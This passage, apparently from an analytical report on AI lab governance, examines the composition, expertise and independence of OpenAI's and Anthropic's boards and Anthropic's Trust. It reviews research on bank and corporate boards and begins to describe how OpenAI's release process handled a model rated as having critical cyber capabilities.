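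The timing of the appointments is consistent with preparing for a stock market listing, but neither company gave that as its reason. Taylor said the two bankers' experience would help OpenAI serve more businesses and people around the world, and Daniela Amodei praised Liddell's record in technology, public service and governance. Companies rarely say they choose directors to reassure investors, so their silence isn't strong evidence against that explanation.

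Listing plans don't explain Ogunlesi's appointment as well, since he joined OpenAI 17 months before it filed. OpenAI already needed enormous amounts of money for data centres, and he had spent his career financing infrastructure. They don't explain Bernanke's appointment well either, because the Trust has no role in selling shares and Anthropic (2026) emphasised his understanding of how economies react to disruption. Listing plans probably explain part of the timing of Liddell's, Vélez's and Vince's appointments, but the companies would have had good reason to recruit finance experts anyway, given the size of their contracts.

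### How long seats stayed empty

The Trust has not had all five seats filled since December 2023. On average, nearly a third of the seats were empty between then and December 2026. The Trust added no one for 18 months after Matheny left.

Anthropic's board has had long vacancies too. About a year passed between Muehlhauser's departure and Hastings's arrival. Kreps's seat stayed empty for at least 129 days. Before Kreps left, all seven seats had been full for at most two months.

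OpenAI doesn't publish a fixed number of board seats, so a departure doesn't necessarily create a vacancy. The nearly nine months when its board had no AI researcher are a better measure of what the board lacked.

Vacancies affect votes and also reduce what a board knows about its company. New directors need time to learn which managers to trust and what the company has tried before. Two of Anthropic's four outside directors and two of the four trustees joined in 2026. At OpenAI, Altman and D'Angelo are the only directors who were on the board before the 2023 crisis.

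A slow search can still be better than a hasty one. Christiano's career shows how few suitable candidates there are. He has led alignment research at OpenAI, served on Anthropic's Trust, worked for the government body that tests both companies' models, and returned to OpenAI as a director of its Foundation. He keeps the government job but, according to the OpenAI Foundation, will stay out of all model evaluations there, so the government loses his help with that work.

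### Do directors need to understand the technology?

Anthropic has mostly chosen generalists. When Liddell joined, Daniela Amodei said that his kind of "judgement and experience" was exactly what the company wanted on its board, according to Anthropic (2026). The OpenAI Foundation made the case for specialists when it appointed Christiano. Taylor said Christiano's technical judgement would strengthen the board's oversight. The disagreement over generalists and specialists is real, but these announcements are weak evidence of what a board needs, because companies write them to praise people they have already chosen.

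Much of a lab board's work has little to do with how models work. Directors have to weigh contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars and decide how to deal with governments. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that in August 2026 Anthropic was coping with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls. An AI researcher has no special insight into either problem. Directors can also hire technical advisers, just as they hire lawyers.

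OpenAI's history gives some support to the case for generalist directors. The board that fired Altman included one of the world's leading AI researchers and an AI policy specialist. Its worst mistakes were testing its evidence poorly, lining up no lasting successor and failing to explain its decision. A former chief executive or an experienced litigator would have been more likely to catch these mistakes.

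Advisers help less when directors don't know they need advice. The retired judges at Harrow, the imaginary lab, didn't know that the number of test attempts mattered. They would have had to suspect a problem before they could hire someone to look for it. If managers and an outside adviser then disagreed, the judges would have had to decide whom to believe, probably based on reputation or confidence. Silicon Valley Bank's directors had a similar problem with their failing risk programme.

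A single expert may not be enough either, because the other directors can't tell when that person is wrong. This is especially awkward at Anthropic, where the expert is the CEO, Dario Amodei. If he tells the board that a safety test is sound, no other director has the research background to challenge him. Two experts can challenge each other, as Kolter and Christiano can on OpenAI's safety committee, and when they disagree, the other directors at least know that the question is unsettled.

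Technical knowledge also goes out of date. Christiano left OpenAI's research team in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though his government work has since involved evaluating current models. A board that insists on directors with the latest technical knowledge will struggle to find them outside the labs.

Some people have experience judging scientific evidence in other fields, which a choice between researchers and generalists overlooks. Narasimhan and Desmond-Hellmann have both had to decide whether trial results justified giving a new drug to patients. According to Kahn, Stubbs has written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question. The flaw in Harrow's report is similar, and someone who had thought about this problem might well ask how many times the testers ran each task. None of the three counts as an AI expert under the strict definition.

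Anthropic's outside directors look somewhat better prepared than the AI column suggests if the skill that matters is judging whether a test supports its conclusion. But only Narasimhan among them has a clear record of this, and he also runs Novartis. Stubbs is a trustee, so he advises the company and helps choose its directors but has no vote on a release.

Knowledge of AI matters most for estimating how likely a model is to cause harm. On how much risk to accept, a researcher's opinion deserves no more weight than a judge's or a doctor's. Generalists can contribute a great deal to that decision, but only if someone they trust has first given them a sound estimate of the risk. A board with two independent AI researchers and several experienced generalists could plausibly both estimate the risk and decide how much to accept. OpenAI has those people but has split them between two boards. Anthropic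 has the generalists but no independent AI researcher.

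## How independent are the independent directors?

Calling a director independent means little unless we say of whom. Directors may depend on the company's managers, founders, investors or the businesses that trade with it. Even a director with none of those ties may have reasons to want the company to make more money.

Yasmin Razavi, one of Anthropic's directors, is independent in some of these ways but not others. She doesn't work for Anthropic, so its managers are not her bosses. But her venture capital firm led one of the company's funding rounds (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*), so she has a clear interest in its financial success. Since the listing, she has also needed the founders' votes to keep her seat, which investors used to fill.

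### Nasdaq's test

Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, whose rules prevent directors with certain ties to the company from counting as independent. Directors don't qualify if they worked for the company in the past three years, or if a close relative was one of its executives in that period. They also don't qualify if the company paid them more than $120,000 in a year for anything except board service. The same applies if they run a business that trades with the company and the payments exceed 5% of the recipient's annual revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. If a director passes these tests, the board must still decide whether any other relationship would interfere with that person's judgement.

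The 5% limit is loose for a company of Anthropic's size. At the third-quarter rate of revenue, a drug company could buy about $3.4 billion of Anthropic's services a year and its chief executive could still qualify as independent. The limit also misses the dependence of a small software company that might collapse without access to a lab's models but provides a tiny fraction of the lab's revenue.

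Owning shares doesn't disqualify a director from counting as independent. That makes sense if the main worry is that directors will side with managers against shareholders, because a director with shares has a reason not to. At a frontier lab, people also worry that directors will side with shareholders against everyone else, and owning shares makes that more likely.

A friendship counts against a director's independence only if the board decides that it matters. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then both researchers at OpenAI, lived in the same house. Six years later Christiano became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. Nothing suggests that this tie affected his work there, and Nasdaq's list would not cover it even if he had been a director. The list also doesn't cover two directors who have invested in the same start-up,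 or a director who hopes the company will offer them a job next year.

A definition of independence based on financial interest can miss obvious ties. Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, independent directors could not have a financial interest in the company. Fried and Reiter note that Sam Altman counted as independent under this definition, even though he was the chief executive.

### OpenAI's directors and their companies

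OpenAI is still private, so Nasdaq's rules don't apply to it. But in 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that most of its directors be independent. Under their definition, which Fried and Reiter quote, independent directors can't be employees or managers and must have no relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment". OpenAI's board decides which directors qualify as independent.

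Several of the outside directors run companies that buy from OpenAI. Bret Taylor's company, Sierra, builds customer service agents partly on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, sells access to those models through its chatbot app. Nubank and BNY were OpenAI customers before their chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the board. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm finances data centres alongside Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power.

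OpenAI sells to so many businesses that it would struggle to find experienced executives with no ties to a customer. These ties matter most when the board discusses decisions that affect business customers, such as pricing or withdrawing a model they rely on. If Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince all recused themselves, five of the nine directors would remain, including Altman.

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means staying out of the discussion and the vote. OpenAI has described a few cases. When it agreed in May 2024 to license content from Reddit, in which Altman owned shares, it said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. In March 2024, after WilmerHale's review, it had announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. But OpenAI doesn't publish a regular list of recusals, so outsiders can't tell how often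 directors who run companies that are OpenAI customers have recused themselves.

### Anthropic's trustees and directors

Anthropic describes its trustees, who hold no shares in the company, as "financially disinterested". Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives the Trust a modest amount to cover its expenses. The phrase "financially disinterested" covers only the trustees, not the directors they elect. American listed companies usually pay outside directors partly in shares.

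Trustees can still hope for a job at Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, managing its relations with governments. The Trust had only three members when it chose Vas Narasimhan for the board in April, so Cuéllar had a third of the votes in selecting a director who supervises the executives Cuéllar now works for.

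There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, and he gave up that position to take the job. But Anthropic did not say in its announcement when it began discussing the job with him, or whether he stayed out of the Trust's business during those discussions. The other trustees have now seen that Anthropic may hire one of them, so any who would like such a job have a reason not to antagonise its executives. Nasdaq's test doesn't address this, because it covers directors and not the trustees who elect them.

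OpenAI has hired one of its overseers too, the former outside director Fidji Simo.

Founders can also influence overseers by choosing them. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the AI law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about how independent the trustees are. The founders' influence has probably faded, since Neil "Buddy" Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving and the trustees themselves chose the other three current members.

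Jay Kreps may have left Anthropic's board because of a conflict of interest, but this is unconfirmed. *Anthropic*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo published by The Information, listed him as still chief executive of the data software company Confluent in May 2026. loops wrote that he had resigned from the board that month "presumably due to a conflict of interest", without saying what the conflict was. If the guess is right, Kreps handled the conflict properly by resigning, though his departure left the Trust one director short for months.

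Sources disagree about which directors the Trust had elected. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, the company's president, among them as of April 2026 and place Chris Liddell in a seat filled by ordinary shareholders. The October list from loops reverses the two, though loops inferred Liddell's position by elimination. That list is more recent and fits better with the Trust's purpose. If Fried and Reiter were right about April, the president then held one of the four seats meant to provide a check on the company's managers.

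### The president on the nominating committee

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a listed company's board candidates. It exempts controlled companies, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects a majority of its board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, KSL reports. The Trust is supposed to be independent of management, but its voting power allows Amodei, a manager, to sit on this committee.

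The exemption has little effect on the four seats the Trust fills. The committee can suggest names, but the trustees choose the directors and can replace any who disappoint them. For those seats, the trustees' independence matters much more than the committee's.

The committee's independence matters more for the other three seats, two of which belong to Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario. Daniela sits on the committee that would normally consider whether to renominate them both, although she could recuse herself. The founders control the general vote, so even a fully independent committee could not force them to accept its candidates. But it could propose someone they had not picked, or decline to recommend an executive, and the founders would then have to overrule it openly.

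The committee also hears about new trustees in advance, so Daniela Amodei can comment on the people who will choose most of the directors supervising her.

The four outside directors have some protection against this influence. Reed Hastings is the lead independent director, a role that usually includes chairing meetings without the executives. Such meetings are useful when the company's president also chairs the board. The safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is an executive at the company.

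### Too close to profit, or too far from investors?

The nine directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards have a different duty on each. At the Foundation they must pursue only the mission of making AI benefit humanity, while at the company they must weigh that mission against profit on most questions. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks they may favor profit. With so many shared directors, she told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still considers the 2025 arrangement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants.

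OpenAI says it shares directors so that "the mission, long-term incentives, and commercial success advance together". Aprill is concerned about what happens when these goals diverge.

Directors can have an incentive to favour profit even if they own no shares. At its original stake of 26%, the Foundation gains $26 billion for every $100 billion added to the company's value. Fried and Reiter point out that the charity's directors can then give more money to causes they favour.

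The first section described a release with a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to a $1 trillion lab and a 1% chance of bankrupting it while causing $10 trillion of damage. A charity that owned 26% of the lab and considered only its endowment would expect to gain about $10.3 billion (0.99 × $13 billion − 0.01 × $260 billion), so it would approve the release, as the other shareholders would. Zico Kolter and Christiano don't vote on the company's board, so they don't have to judge their own decisions. But as Foundation directors they still benefit from a bigger endowment.

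Jesse Fried (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, a Wall Street Journal opinion article. He warns investors that mission directors are not accountable to them and may own little or no equity. His longer paper with Reiter calls these directors "agents without principals". An ordinary director who makes a terrible decision can lose the next election, but mission directors choose their own successors, or answer to people who do, so in Fried's view nobody can correct them. He thinks they may harm investors without helping anyone else.

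These criticisms are more compatible than they look. OpenAI's investors can't easily remove its directors, as Fried says, and the directors still have reasons to want the company to make more money, as Aprill says. A board could give in to commercial pressure for years and then do something rash that nobody could prevent. Fried and Reiter accept that OpenAI's directors may be tempted to put growth ahead of the mission, but argue that critics have worried so much about mission directors doing too little that they have overlooked the danger of their doing too much.

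### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried's main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to give it an eleven-seat board on which nine directors would choose their own successors. The board looked after the brand's social mission and integrity. Unilever controlled operations and finances and appointed the chief executive, so these directors had much less power than the OpenAI Foundation has.

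For two decades, Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes in private. For example, the directors say they persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in territories Israel has occupied since 1967 and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and several lawsuits followed.

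In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, against the directors' wishes. The directors sued and won some concessions in a settlement, including a promise to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. They sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement.

Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors from Ben & Jerry's board, and the rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The dispute was still going a year later. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns* (Brady, 2026) reports that the board and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation are suing Magnum, and that the foundation says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum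 calls the foundation's account a "mischaracterization".

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and also defeated their own purpose. The second claim is well supported, since the licensee ended up with stronger rights than before. The harm to investors is harder to measure. Fried and Reiter link the dispute to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value, but Unilever also published disappointing results that month, and the news report they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, but the headline they cite links it to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales were real costs, but probably much smaller than the fall in market value.

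The ice cream business has done well despite the fight. Magnum reported that the brand grew by 9% in the first nine months of 2026, and Brady puts its revenue at more than $1 billion.

The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes it discusses.

### Does the comparison fit AI labs?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where mission directors can override investors and the mission was sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count OpenAI's attempt to fire Altman in 2023 as the second case of double trouble, because it nearly destroyed the company and researchers concerned about safety later left. This is a weaker example than Ben & Jerry's because it is unclear that the directors were pursuing the safety mission they supposedly undermined. WilmerHale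 concluded that worries about product safety did not cause the firing, and Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other motives.

Another explanation for both episodes is that the directors overestimated how far their formal powers would take them. At OpenAI, they had legal authority but could not make the staff stay. At Ben & Jerry's, they could object to a licence but did not control the money, the managers or the website. Making the directors accountable to investors might have prevented the confrontations, but so might better judgement about what they could achieve.

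The mission matters too. The ice cream directors moved into a conflict far from the environmental and farming causes in the company's founding documents, while a lab director who objects to a dangerous model is dealing with the company's main product and the reason the job exists. But "the long-term benefit of humanity" is broad enough that a future trustee could use it to justify almost any cause. Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow over the decades for this reason, as new people replace the ones investors know today.

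Supporters of mission directors can reply that the purpose of the design is to free directors from investors. If investors could replace a director for delaying a profitable release, the director would offer little protection when a profitable release is dangerous. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could pose a major threat, that governments have limited ability to regulate it, and that mission directors could benefit society. But they doubt that one or two cautious labs would achieve much, because competitors would take up the projects those labs abandoned.

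These people also face some legal checks. The attorneys general can intervene if the OpenAI Foundation neglects its mission, though Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the staff or the political will. Anthropic and some of its shareholders can go to court if the trustees break the Trust's rules. These checks can stop directors from ignoring their duties, but they do much less to stop directors who follow the rules from making bad decisions.

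Anthropic originally guarded against bad decisions by letting a large supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Its legal advisers called this "a kind of failsafe". Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and think it makes Anthropic safer for investors than OpenAI, although it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

Fried and Reiter were writing in May 2026, before the listing. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now jointly overrule the Trust, the failsafe may no longer protect outside investors as they described. A trustee who wants to preserve the Trust would then have less reason to worry about upsetting investors and more reason to worry about upsetting the founders.

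## What does research on other companies show about board size, expertise and independence?

Fried and Reiter base their case against mission directors on three companies. Other researchers have studied the boards of thousands of ordinary companies, but they nearly always ask whether a board made shareholders richer, and seldom whether it protected anyone else.

### Why it is hard to identify causes

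In a survey of the field, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest that the results of many board studies reflect both how companies choose directors and what those directors then do. For example, if companies with many independent directors turn out to be less profitable than others, the directors may have made bad decisions, or the companies may have added independent directors to reassure investors after poor results.

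Researchers can't assign directors to companies at random, so the more convincing studies use events that changed a board for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, such as a new law or a director's death.

### Financial experts on bank boards

Researchers have used the financial crisis of 2007–2008 to study whether expert directors prevent losses. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, collected the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. They gave each member a point for each of 14 qualifications, six of them in finance, and averaged the scores for each board. They compared these averages with losses from January 2007 to September 2008 at the 25 banks with usable figures.

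Banks whose directors had more experience in finance lost less. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much banks differ, was associated with losses about 37% lower relative to assets. (The reported figure of 46% treats a change in logarithms as a percentage.) Directors' education and management experience had no statistically significant link with losses.

Much of the contrast was between private and state-owned banks. After adjusting for size, state-owned banks lost three times as much as private ones. Their board members met an average of 0.39 of the six finance criteria, compared with 1.51 at private banks, and the politicians on their boards had almost no financial experience.

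A reckless chief executive might choose directors who won't understand the risks, which would produce the same pattern. Hau and Thum therefore looked only at differences in expertise that they could predict from state ownership and the share of political appointees, neither of which a chief executive controls, and the link remained. But state ownership might also lead to losses in ways unrelated to directors' knowledge. Hau and Thum found little support for the ones they considered, such as lower executive pay, though 25 banks are too few to rule them all out.

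*Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) reviews studies from other countries. Most of the studies linked expert boards to better performance, though quite a few results were mixed or unclear. Hau, Radach and Thum concede that this does not directly show that expertise improves performance, but they consider a causal effect very plausible.

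*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found nearly the opposite at large American banks. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. An earlier draft (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) covers 193 to 322 financial companies a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. It defines experts broadly, including finance professors and professional investors as well as bankers, and about a quarter of independent directors qualified.

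In the draft, banks whose boards had one standard deviation more expertise had share returns about 5 percentage points lower over 2007 and 2008, when the average bank's shares fell by 40%. This link disappeared in the full sample once the researchers accounted for each bank's property loans and mortgage securities, but it persisted among the larger banks. Large banks with more experts on their boards also had less capital to absorb losses.

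Minton and colleagues could not use a law or other outside event to separate cause from effect, and they warn that banks already inclined to take risks may have recruited more experts. They did check whether powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp risky plans, and found no evidence of it.

Studies of banks disagree about whether financial expertise on the board helps. Fernandes and Fich (2009) studied 398 American banks and found that those whose outside directors had more financial experience had better share returns during the financial crisis and were less likely to fail. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 small German cooperative banks and found that financial expertise went with more risk and no better performance. Country alone doesn't explain the disagreement.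 Fernandes and Fich measured expertise in years of banking experience, which may explain part of it.

These results are compatible if expertise makes directors better at whatever they are trying to do. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of shareholders' money and much more in deposits, and its managers propose two investments.

| | 90% chance | 10% chance | Expected result for shareholders | Expected result for everyone |
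|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment A | Gain of $0.3 billion | Loss of $4 billion | –$0.13 billion | –$0.13 billion |
| Investment B | Gain of $1 billion | Loss of $15 billion | +$0.4 billion | –$0.6 billion |

A director who understands neither investment may approve both. An expert who works for the shareholders will reject A but approve B, because depositors or taxpayers would bear $10 billion of B's possible loss. That expert will reduce losses at a bank whose managers keep proposing investments like A, but may increase them at a bank that would otherwise have been too cautious to buy B.

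The evidence fits this explanation reasonably well, but nobody has shown that it is right. Before the crisis, Germany's state-owned banks earned about €40,000 a year per employee, against €200,000 at the private banks, so they seem to have been bad at investing rather than taking risks to benefit their owners. With so few banks, this gap could be due to chance. In America, banks with more experts had better share returns in 2006, just before the crash. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) offered this explanation alongside another, that experts are more comfortable with complicated products because they know them well, and left both for others to test.

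### Independence and the cost of information

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) uses a change made by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required listed American companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees. Some companies already met this rule, while others had to recruit outsiders whether or not they wanted to. Comparing the two groups makes it much less likely that a company's troubles explain the change in its board.

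Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), a preliminary version whose figures may differ from the published ones, covers 2,897 companies. It uses three measures to estimate how hard it is to find out about each company: how many stock analysts follow it, how much they disagree and how wrong their forecasts are.

On average, adding outside directors made no clear difference to performance, but the effect depended on how easy information was to obtain. Where it was easy to obtain, raising outsiders' share of the board by ten percentage points increased the return on assets by 2.9 percentage points. Where it was hard to obtain, the same change reduced the return by 3.9 points. Both effects are large, given that the companies' typical return was about 15%.

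Some of the draft's other estimates are too large to take literally. One is that giving outsiders a majority at a company where information was easy to get raised its share returns by 387 percentage points over five years. The direction of the results is probably more reliable than their size. The measure of information is also indirect, because directors receive papers that analysts never see.

New directors can sometimes make information easier to get. In *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2012) studied 1,892 companies around the time stock exchanges began requiring most directors to be independent. In preliminary results, companies that had to add independent directors generally became more open, and their managers published more frequent and precise forecasts. But where managers were entrenched, for instance because they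 owned a lot of shares, forecasts became less frequent and less precise. Other measures of openness did not show this reversal.

### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) presents a mathematical model of why managers might withhold information from their boards. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also gives the directors more reason and ability to intervene. Independent directors monitor more closely, so the chief executive may be reluctant to tell them much.

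For example, the chief executive of Harrow, the imaginary lab, knows that a new model has a security flaw and wants to release it anyway. If she tells the directors, she gains 10 points because their advice will improve the product, but she loses 20 points if they cancel the release. A friendly board that knew about the flaw would cancel 20% of the time, and a strict one 60%. If she says nothing, she neither gains nor loses points.

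She expects to gain 6 points by speaking up to the friendly board (10 − 0.2 × 20), so she does. She expects to lose 2 points by speaking up to the strict board (10 − 0.6 × 20), so she keeps quiet. As a result, the friendly board stops one flawed release in five, while the strict board stops none because it never hears about the flaw.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be best for shareholders, but this depends on the chief executive controlling what the directors learn. If Harrow's internal auditors told the board about the flaw directly, she would gain nothing by keeping quiet, and the strict board would stop three flawed releases in five. She would also have more reason to speak up if she expected the directors to discover the flaw later and fire her for hiding it. The model therefore supports giving directors their own sources of information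 at least as strongly as it supports choosing friendly directors.

Real boards also seem to face a trade-off between monitoring and advice. In *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) found that companies overpaid their chief executives less, and tied decisions to replace them more closely to performance, when most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main board committees. But those directors gave weaker strategic advice. A board with only four outside directors, like Anthropic's in October 2026, can hardly avoid giving them a lot of committee work.

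### Board size and complex companies

Many economists have favoured small boards, which they consider more efficient and harder for a chief executive to influence. In *Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) argued that complex companies are different because their managers need more advice, and found that these companies had larger boards with more outside directors.

Coles and colleagues measured success by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Q rose with board size at complex companies but fell with it at simple ones, a pattern they traced to the number of outside directors. They also found some evidence that companies spending heavily on research had more insiders on their boards, and that Q at these companies rose with the insiders' share of seats.

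Frontier labs are complex and depend heavily on research, so the study gives them reasons to add both outsiders and insiders to their boards. Only one of the nine directors on OpenAI's company board is an executive, and none leads the company's research. An inside researcher would know things that outsiders could not easily learn, but would also work for the chief executive.

The direction of cause is uncertain here too, because a successful company may find it easier to attract directors. Complexity is also hard to measure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025) points out that earlier studies relied on crude measures, such as a company's size or number of business segments, which may reflect other differences between companies.

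Larger boards may also be more cautious, possibly because large groups have to compromise, which rules out extreme decisions. In the 2010 draft by Minton and colleagues, each extra director was associated with smaller daily swings in a bank's share price, but the difference was only 0.02 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.25.

### When independent directors leave

*Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) covers American companies between 1999 and 2010. After an independent director left unexpectedly, the company tended to have worse share returns and profits. It was also more likely to correct its past accounts or face a lawsuit from shareholders, and it made worse acquisitions. Share prices fell when companies announced the departures, which suggests investors saw them as bad news.

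Losing a good director might cause these problems, or directors might leave because they see trouble coming. To tell the two apart, the researchers looked at directors who died, since they hadn't left to avoid a scandal. If losing a director caused the trouble, similar trouble should follow deaths. The evidence better fitted the second explanation, that directors leave because they anticipate bad events, as Gocek (2017) notes in a summary for investors.

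An outside director has good reason to resign before bad news breaks. Outsiders who stay may lose a good reputation, while executives who leave the board usually have to give up their jobs as well, according to Business Ethics' *The Dark Side of Independent Board Members* (2010), which reported on an earlier version of the research. A company may therefore lose its independent directors when it needs them most.

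The three departures from OpenAI's board before the 2023 crisis don't clearly fit this pattern, because they helped cause the crisis by changing who had a majority. The study is also little help in interpreting a single resignation, such as Jay Kreps's from Anthropic's board. Even if departures in general are a warning sign, many have innocent explanations.

### Boards that know about AI

Researchers have recently begun to study whether companies do better when their directors understand AI. The best-known work comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. *Digitally Savvy Boards* (Woerner, 2025) covers 2,788 listed American companies with revenue above $1 billion. The researchers searched the biographies of 28,779 directors for 162 words connected with AI and other new technologies. They called a board "savvy" if at least three of its directors qualified.

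About 26% of boards passed. Return on equity, which is profit relative to shareholders' money, averaged 10.9 percentage points above the industry average at their companies and 3.8 points below it at the rest.

In the team's earlier 2019 study, having one or two savvy directors made no difference. One chair told the researchers that when the board had two such directors, "they talked mostly to each other", but with a third, technology became part of every discussion. This may be relevant to labs, since few AI researchers sit on their boards, but it is one person's recollection.

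The team's follow-up article, Weill, Woerner and Banner's *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, has a stronger title than this kind of study can support. Profitable technology companies may attract directors who know about AI, and the companies with savvy boards were also worth much more on average. The result also depends on the choice of keywords. When the researchers repeated their 2019 search in 2024 with the original keywords, 72% of boards passed and the link with performance had vanished. It reappeared after they updated the list. Updating it was reasonable because the technology had changed, but the result needs to be confirmed with a list fixed in advance.

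Estimates of how many directors understand AI vary widely. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 2.7% of directors at S&P 500 companies disclose expertise in AI (reported in Business Chief, 2026). If 26% of the boards in the MIT sample had at least three savvy directors, then at least 7.5% of all the directors qualified. The samples differ, but the MIT definition is probably also looser. Every frontier lab's board would probably meet it, so it can't help us compare them.

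Even if AI-savvy directors do increase profits, they may not make a company safer. They might raise profits by encouraging managers to adopt AI faster and with fewer checks. The MIT study also used data only from 2021 to early 2024, and a rare disaster may not occur in such a short period. A researcher studying American bank boards in 2006, before the financial crisis, would have found that financial experts were associated with better share returns, and might have recommended appointing more of them.

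### What applies to AI labs

The findings about information probably apply best to AI labs, because they don't depend on what the directors are trying to achieve. A director who can't find out about a dangerous test result can't protect shareholders or the public. Labs are probably among the companies where such information is hard for outside directors to get, since much of the evidence about a new model comes from the company's own staff. Stock analysts now follow Anthropic, but they mainly study its revenue and costs. If Duchin and colleagues are right, adding independent directors to a lab without giving them better information could do little good, or even some harm.

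Whether the studies of expertise apply here depends on whose interests the experts serve. None of the studies covers people like Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who understand the technology and have a duty to put a public mission first. Mission directors who lack technical knowledge have a closer match in the politicians on German bank boards, who represented the public and whose banks lost the most money. The comparison is imperfect because the politicians also had parties and voters to please, but it suggests that serving a public purpose doesn't make up for failing to understand the business.

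The research on surprise departures gives outsiders a reason to ask why a director has left a lab, although the labs have too few directors to test whether the pattern holds there. The results on board size and AI-savvy directors are much less useful for judging safety, because they are measured in market value and return on equity, which mostly leave out harm to people who don't own shares.

Studies of banks are more relevant, since depositors and taxpayers can suffer when a bank fails. But a bank's bad loans eventually appear in its own accounts, where researchers can count them. If criminals used an AI lab's model to attack a hospital, most of the damage would fall on the hospital and its patients, and it might not show up in the lab's accounts.

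## What can a board see and stop before a risky model is released?

Research on ordinary companies suggests that outside directors do little good without information, so it probably matters a lot when a safety report reaches them. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, managers decide whether to release a model. Directors can overrule them, but neither company's published policy requires a release to wait for the board, with one exception at Anthropic.

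### A release at OpenAI

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it has since released, shows how the process works when the risk is high. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities and paused some internal development (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*). By 1 September it had decided that Astra did have them, making it the first OpenAI model to receive this rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

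The rating triggered extra rules under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on its most serious risks. Models rated High, the level below Critical, need adequate safeguards before release. Models rated Critical also need adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

OpenAI's staff test a model and report on what it can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions and can ask managers for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But managers don't need the committee's approval to go ahead.

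Accounts conflict over who now does the first step. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, weeks before the company rated Astra. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). This matters to directors because they can question the head of one team more easily than staff spread across several departments.

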